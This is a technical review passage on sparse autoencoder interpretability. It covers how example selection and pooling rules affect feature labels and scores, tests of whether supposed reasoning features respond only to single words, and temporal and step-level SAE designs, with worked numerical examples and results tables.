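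### Top examples or the whole range

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that explanations of SAE features written from the examples that activated the feature most strongly were concise and specific but often didn't fit the weaker activations. Examples drawn from ten bands of activation strength covered more of the feature's activity but sometimes led to explanations too broad to be useful.

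One way to catch a wrong label is to write new texts that fit it and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it more strongly than any example Neuronpedia had listed. This case was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

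The length of the excerpts also matters. Paulo and colleagues showed the explaining model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, which they expect to miss features that depend on longer contexts. Delisle and Tan used up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of strengths, with at most 32 tokens before the target. They also tested explanations on passages where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction was active. This test is harder because a label like "legal text" may separate a feature's passages from random ones but not from those of a closely related feature.

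Some features cannot be named well from any selection of input tokens. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The passages that activate this feature have no simple description, and its explanation scored only 0.6 when a language model used the explanation to recognise those passages. Reading what the model writes when the feature is strengthened gives a simpler description.

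### How much the choice of examples changes the score

A language model's score for an explanation also depends on which examples it is given. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanation and the explanation's wording, and compared three SAE designs.

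They used four scores. Simulation is the correlation score that Bricken and colleagues also used. Detection tests recognition of whole passages, and fuzzing tests recognition of marked tokens. Purity measures whether passages that fit the explanation activate the feature more strongly than others.

To see whether each feature kept its score, they computed the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

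The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores hardly distinguish one feature from another. For Pythia-160M, the results were:

| Score | New draw of examples | New corpus | New explaining model | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
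| Detection | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Purity | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the SAE design accounted for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on one model and 62% on the other. The design had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

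A low score on a new corpus can be legitimate, because a feature for legal language may have little to respond to in computer code. But the ten highest-scoring features also overlapped less than would be expected by chance between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

These results undermine rankings of individual features more than they undermine averages. If the draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each feature's score, and the errors are independent, the error in an average over 250 features has a standard deviation of about 0.013. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. An ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally easy to explain, which leaves little difference to measure.

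On Pythia, two of the SAE designs differed on average by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores but by 0.01 in fuzzing scores. A claim that one design is more interpretable may therefore hold for only one score.

The corpora were small, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so a feature active at one token in 10,000 would have only about 32 active tokens. A larger sample of examples for each feature would presumably reduce the noise. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the explaining model, and how many examples they used and how they chose them.

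### Reasoning features that respond to single words

Misnaming a feature matters most when the name attributes a sophisticated ability to the model. Several research groups have compared worked solutions with ordinary text to find features that represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

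They cut the texts into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in each passage. They then ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average strengths divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them, typically three, into ordinary passages.

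In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45–90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and 23–66% had a large response of 0.8 or more. On the two Gemma 2 models, 43–56% of the features had any response, and large responses were rare.

The lower threshold probably lets in too many features. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its largest response, which makes a feature more likely to pass the threshold by chance. They also compared the altered passages with the originals, so disrupting the text could account for part of the response. Inserting unrelated words would have shown how large that part was.

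A second measurement is the share of each feature's total activation that falls on 30 different tokens. This share was above half for 30–52% of the top-ranked features on difficult mathematics problems and for 63–78% on general questions.

The two measurements can give different results. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, 90% of the features chosen on the mathematics data responded to inserted words, but only 32% had concentrated activations. A word may be enough to activate a feature that is also active in many other contexts.

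A language model proposed an explanation for each of 248 features that did not respond to inserted words, then tried to disprove each explanation. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal academic language.

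This is good evidence that a feature shouldn't be named "reasoning" just because it activates more strongly in worked solutions, but weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Because no feature passed, the results don't show how often the test would wrongly reject a correct name. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features.

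Their method of choosing candidates may also have favoured features for single words. It keeps only the highest activation strength in each passage, so it ranks a brief, strong activation above a moderate one that lasts throughout. They tried two other ranking measures and got similar results, but both also started from that highest strength.

### Last-token, mean and max pooling

An SAE gives a feature one strength per token, so researchers need a rule to describe its strength in a whole text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the common pooling rules are

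$$\text{last} = f_i(x_T), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t), \qquad \text{max} = \max_t f_i(x_t)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens. Feature A responds to the third word, and feature B to the topic:

| | Strengths | Last | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Feature B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Max pooling ranks A far above B, mean pooling ranks B slightly above A, and last-token pooling does not detect A at all. If the fourth token is a full stop, removing it reverses the order under last-token pooling, which then gives A a strength of 6 and B a strength of 2, while mean pooling gives both a strength of 2.

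Text length also affects both the mean and the maximum. If A's word occurs once in a text of 100 tokens, A's mean falls to 0.06 while its maximum stays at 6. A longer text also gives every feature more chances to reach a high maximum.

Some studies record only whether a feature is active. Mean and max pooling then give the same result, because both are above zero if the feature is active on any token. With 15 active features per token, a 30-token sentence could have up to 450 active features under mean or max pooling, but only about 15 under last-token pooling. Two unrelated sentences would share many of the features counted by mean or max pooling, since both contain common words and punctuation.

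Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the features active in 300 sentences across languages, scripts and rewordings. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other exactly. Karne measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. The averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B were:

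| What differs between the sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only | 0.73 |
| Wording only | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, same script) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Script, language and meaning | 0.13 |

These effects had the same order under last-token and mean pooling, but only last-token pooling clearly separated the related sentences from the unrelated ones. Larger sets of active features may explain this difference. Karne therefore used the last token for the main results.

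That choice also affects the test of the labels. Karne took features whose labels described a topic or meaning and that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They also missed it in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin script, although only the letters differed.

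A miss means the feature was inactive at the final token. It could still have been active earlier in the sentence, so some misses may reflect a change in where the feature activates rather than a failure to respond to the meaning. This is less likely to affect the comparison between scripts because the words and their order are identical.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares max pooling with summing a feature's strengths. Summing ranks the features of one text in the same order as averaging. The test kept 128 features for each chat message. A language model then read the features' descriptions and tried to pick the right message out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with max pooling and 87.0% with sums, presumably because a rare word identifies a message well.

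The results were less clear on how completely the features described the message. In head-to-head comparisons of feature lists, a language model chose the max-pooled list 67.0% of the time and the summed list 60.2% of the time. The summed list scored higher on similarity to a summary of the message, at 0.647 against 0.617 for the max-pooled list.

Averaging the activations before running the SAE can give a different result from averaging the feature strengths afterwards. Suppose a feature's encoder scores, before ReLU removes the negative ones, are −2, −2, 6 and −2. Averaging after ReLU gives 1.5, but averaging the activations first gives a score of 0, so the feature is inactive. An SAE trained on single tokens also reconstructs averaged activations badly. In the same study, its error was 35.5% of the squared length of the averaged activations, compared with 16.2% for single tokens.

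SAEs trained on averages avoid this problem. Their features won 87.9% of the completeness comparisons but identified the right message only 73.9% of the time. Part of the advantage in completeness may come from the labels, because the language model that named these features read whole messages, while for ordinary features it saw individual tokens marked in the text. The judge read only the labels, so broader labels could win even if the features had captured the same information.

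### Why a per-token loss may favour local features

Better pooling can't recover a property that the SAE never learned. Topic, language and tone are properties of whole passages, but an ordinary SAE has to represent them again at every token.

Suppose a feature adds 4 to the training loss at each token where it is active. A passage's topic contributes a component of length 1 to each of 100 activations, and one word contributes a component of length 5 to a single activation. A feature for the word lowers the squared error by 25, which outweighs the added 4. A feature for the topic would lower it by only 1 at each token, so the loss is lower if the SAE leaves the topic out. A method that could record the topic once for the whole passage would lower the total squared error by 100 and add only 4 to the loss.

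If the topic's component varies around the point where it becomes worth representing, its feature will switch on and off within a passage for no obvious reason. A label like "ocean biology" may fit all the passages where the feature is strongest without explaining why it is active at one token and inactive at the next.

Ma and colleagues give a related argument about L1 penalties. In their model, an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a second part that varies with how the reasoning is phrased. Suppose both parts have an average squared length of 1, but the second is spread evenly over 100 directions. With $\lambda = 0.4$, shrinkage lowers every strength by 0.2 and sets any below 0.2 to zero. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. Components in the other directions are typically about 0.1, so most become zero, and the code keeps about 1% of their total squared length.

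Neither argument shows that a per-token loss always favours features for single words. A feature for a topic that is prominent at every token lowers the average error far more than a feature for a rare word. The loss disadvantages properties that are weak at each token or spread over many directions.

### Training features to persist

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep a single token's activation as the input but reward some features for staying active across tokens. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level properties. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and all the features must also reconstruct it together.

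An additional loss compares the high-level features at neighbouring tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be their strengths at the second token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ their strengths at the first, and $s$ the cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ pairs, half of the loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

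and the other half exchanges the roles of the two tokens. With two pairs, a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs gives a value of 0.37. If the features had the same strengths at every token of every text, all similarities would be 1 and the value would be higher, at 0.69. The SAE therefore can't lower this loss by keeping the same features active everywhere.

On Gemma 2 2B, the new loss had almost no cost in reconstruction. Smoothness below is the largest jump in a feature's strength between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the activation and averaged over features, so lower values are smoother:

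| SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, high-level features | Smoothness, all features | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | – | 0.13 | 0.83 |

The temporal SAE as a whole was no smoother than the BatchTopK SAE. The loss mainly sorted persistent features into the high-level group and more changeable ones into the rest.

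Bhalla and colleagues then trained classifiers on the features of tokens from exam questions to predict each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and the subject of that question. Temporal SAEs did better than the other SAEs at predicting the question and its subject, and about as well at predicting part of speech. The result for subjects is more convincing than the result for questions, since the loss directly rewards similar features for tokens from the same text.

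The choice of tokens to compare affects what the SAE learns. On Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier token from the same text, instead of with its neighbour, raised accuracy at identifying the question by 0.11. It lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10 and on subjects by 0.02.

When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, many features changed sharply at the boundaries, but some stayed active in the next text. They suggest that the model retains the earlier context. The encoder receives only the current activation, so that activation must contain information about the earlier text, but the loss also favours features that respond to such information. In a test with 30 features, steering with the high-level ones changed the topic of the model's text while keeping it more coherent than steering with features from other SAEs.

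### Features for a whole reasoning step

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes whole steps of a written solution instead of individual tokens. The encoder is a language model that processes the earlier steps and the current one, then compresses its final hidden state into a sparse vector. A second language model receives the earlier steps and this vector and has to reproduce the text of the current step. Because the second model already receives the earlier steps, the vector only needs to contain what the current step adds.

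They trained classifiers to predict properties of each step. For comparison, they used an ordinary SAE in two ways, taking either the features of the step's last token or a learned combination over all its tokens. The first three rows give accuracy as a percentage, and the last gives the error in tokens:

| Property | Most common answer or average | SAE, last token | SAE, all tokens | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
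|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.5 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 |
| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| Logical connection, MATH-500 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Step length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Combining all the tokens helped most with judging whether a step followed logically from the previous ones. It made almost no difference to judging correctness on MATH-500, where the ordinary SAE did slightly better than both step-level versions.

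The largest gain is in predicting length, partly because the training loss requires the vector to contain enough information to reproduce the step, including its length. The features are also much less sparse than those of an ordinary SAE, with 16–29% active on average.

Yang and colleagues take the correctness results as a sign that language models have some information about whether a step is right before they write it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the encoder has already read the finished step. The encoder is also trained to reproduce text, so its features may describe the written solution without showing how the original model produced it.
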